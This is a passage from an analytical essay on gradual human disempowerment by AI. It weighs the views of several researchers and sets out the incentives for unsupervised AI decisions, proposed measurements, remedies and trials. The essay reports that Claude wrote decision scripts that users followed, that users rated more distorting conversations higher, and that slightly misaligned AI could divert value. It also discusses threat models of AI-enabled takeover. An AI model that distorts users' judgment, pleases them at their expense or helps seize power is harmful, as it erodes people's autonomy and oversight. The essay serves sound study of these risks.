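He also doubted that owning capital would protect people, because property rights depend on the state to enforce them. Another participant added that someone who loses her savings today can still work, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This participant also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. But that restriction helps rich people more than AI systems, so it is better evidence that power is becoming concentrated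 than that everyone is losing it.

Good advice may also fail to solve a collective problem. Imagine ten companies, each deciding whether to let AI make its important decisions without human approval. Doing so gains a company 3 points but costs all ten companies, including itself, 1 point each through the damage to institutions they share. Each company gains 2 points by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, each loses

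10 − 3 = 7 points

An honest adviser to any one company would explain all this and still recommend going ahead. A tax of slightly more than 2 points on unsupervised decisions would change that recommendation. The advisers might help the companies agree on the tax, but someone would have to collect it.

Davidson thinks such agreements would be fairly easy, because only a few states and companies matter, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. But when he tried to make the strongest case against his view, he found a serious obstacle. One country's AI would need to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the second country may refuse for fear of giving away secrets. The aligned-advisers argument is therefore much stronger if people can verify each other's systems.

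People might not choose truthful advisers, either. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's model Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, value judgments or actions. In some, Claude wrote complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Such conversations also became more common over time in the feedback users submitted, for reasons the researchers couldn't determine.

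The study measured the potential for harm to individuals, not actual harm or a loss of influence over institutions, and it covered one company's product. Still, the ratings give reason to doubt that customers will demand the advisers that are best for them. A company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make them worse advisers.

### Is it really a separate scenario?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is a useful way of looking at other risks but not an important risk of its own. The versions he finds convincing either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. He guesses that a future where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

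Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says that if an aligned AI is one that does roughly what its developer wants, the convincing versions of his scenario don't require misalignment or a small ruling group. He agrees that alignment would solve the problem if it means an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on careful reflection. People who plan to rely on alignment should therefore say which kind they expect to get.

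Davidson also found an intermediate case more convincing than he had expected. AI systems might never seek power but still be slightly misaligned, and people might have to use them to stay competitive even though the systems divert most of the value to worthless ends. Those who profit might come to believe that this is fine, and companies might stop offering AI that tells them otherwise. Davidson still thought this unlikely, partly because AI systems clever enough to run the economy could also work on improving alignment.

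For a planner, overlap with another scenario matters only if work on that scenario would also address this one, and often it wouldn't. For example, checking models for secret loyalties doesn't help citizens whose government has stopped needing their taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extreme power concentration has a 10% chance of happening, and that a third of that comes from a slow economic process with no plot behind it. If Davidson's factor of ten is right, the disempowerment of everyone adds 1%. Measures against the slow process would then address about 4.3% in total, over four times the 1% from the disempowerment of everyone alone. Adding the full 10% to a separate estimate for gradual disempowerment would count some futures twice.

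Another objection is that groups have always gained and lost power through ordinary politics. In a comment on the paper, Matthew Barnett noted that the aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret, and he asked whether a peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. He is questioning whether disempowerment would be bad more than whether it can be prevented. Former aristocrats still lived under laws made by other humans with similar needs. Whether the comparison extends to AI depends on whether people would keep enough protection to live well, and on whether the AI systems that replace them have lives that matter morally.

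Estimates of the danger still vary widely. According to Wiblin, Duvenaud sees a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though this estimate includes risks other than gradual disempowerment.

### What researchers have proposed and tried

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring people's influence directly, for example by tracking the share of income that goes to human labour, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated laws have become. They propose limits such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI systems owning assets. Taxes on AI revenue could fund people's incomes and subsidise their participation in important work. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. They acknowledge that a country which restricts AI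 may fall behind others, so the stronger limits would need international agreement.

Some of the measuring has begun. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) estimates how much the abilities of existing AI tools overlap with the skills of American workers. The tools could technically perform skills worth about 11.7% of all wages, but the index does not predict job losses, which depend on what companies, workers and regulators do.

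Actual job losses are harder to attribute. *GAGI* (2026), which proposes a measure of national income adjusted for inequality, reports that American employers blamed AI for 27,645 job cuts in the first quarter of 2026, and that AI became the most common reason they gave. Those cuts affected only about 0.02% of American workers, and employers may prefer blaming AI to admitting other problems. No other G7 country publishes comparable figures. Weekly wages in the industries most exposed to AI have risen 16.7% since autumn 2022, compared with 7.5% across the economy. So far, workers in those industries don't seem to have lost their bargaining power, although average wages can leave out people who lost their jobs or never got one.

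There is less evidence about remedies. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the lessons of an AI literacy course to the harmful patterns that Sharma and colleagues found. Its author made the matches after reading their study, warns that this invites rationalisation, and calls part of the result speculative. Nobody has yet shown that people who take the course become harder to mislead.

Researchers also disagree about where to begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Davidson thinks people will probably keep control of culture if they keep their money. A funder who agrees with *Memetic Capture* might pay for efforts to limit manipulative AI products, while one who agrees with Davidson might fund work on taxes and ownership.

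Trials could help settle such questions. A public agency might let AI draft decisions in some randomly chosen offices and leave the others unchanged. After two years, it could plant errors in the drafts and see how often officials still caught and overruled them. The results would help show whether requiring human approval preserves real control, though they would reveal little about the fate of whole states. One reader of Kulveit and colleagues' paper wanted more concrete ideas like this, and suggested working directly on the underlying conditions instead of trying to do something "systemic".

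### How it differs from a sudden power grab

| | Sudden power grab | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What people can learn now | How to find hidden loyalties and who controls powerful AI, but little about how a real attempt would go | How growing reliance on AI affects wages, decisions and public services |
| What becomes irreversible | Control of armed forces and AI systems, perhaps within weeks | Skills, bargaining power and the ability to run institutions without AI, at different times |
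| What preparation consists of | Audits, several AI suppliers and protection for whistleblowers | Agreed warning signs, secure incomes, staff who can still do the work and quicker ways to change the law |

Gradual disempowerment is easier to study because its early stages are happening in public. It is harder to tell which changes are permanent. A government can cancel an AI contract next year, but if it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, it may need a decade to train replacements. Keeping some of those people employed costs little compared with rebuilding the service later.

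The two scenarios can also occur in sequence. Kulveit thinks the slow loss of influence makes coups more likely, since officials and soldiers who have already lost their roles can't refuse to take part. Some preparation helps with both scenarios. For example, requiring human approval for important military orders makes an army harder to seize and keeps human judgment in military decisions.

"Hard to influence" here mostly means that nobody knows how well the available policies work. Governments can tax AI revenue, require human approval and protect people's incomes. These policies may prove weak if competition is fierce or if citizens have already lost their bargaining power, and in the last stage there may be no options left. But there is too little evidence to say that the policies would be weak in the early stages, because hardly anyone has tested them.

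That supports funding small trials and better measurements before large campaigns. Duvenaud calls the subject "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than work on AI systems that turn against their users, which he considers underfunded too. But he notes that the two may need somewhat different skills. A labour economist or a specialist in public administration might contribute little to technical alignment, so that field would lose little if she spent a year finding out which of these interventions work.
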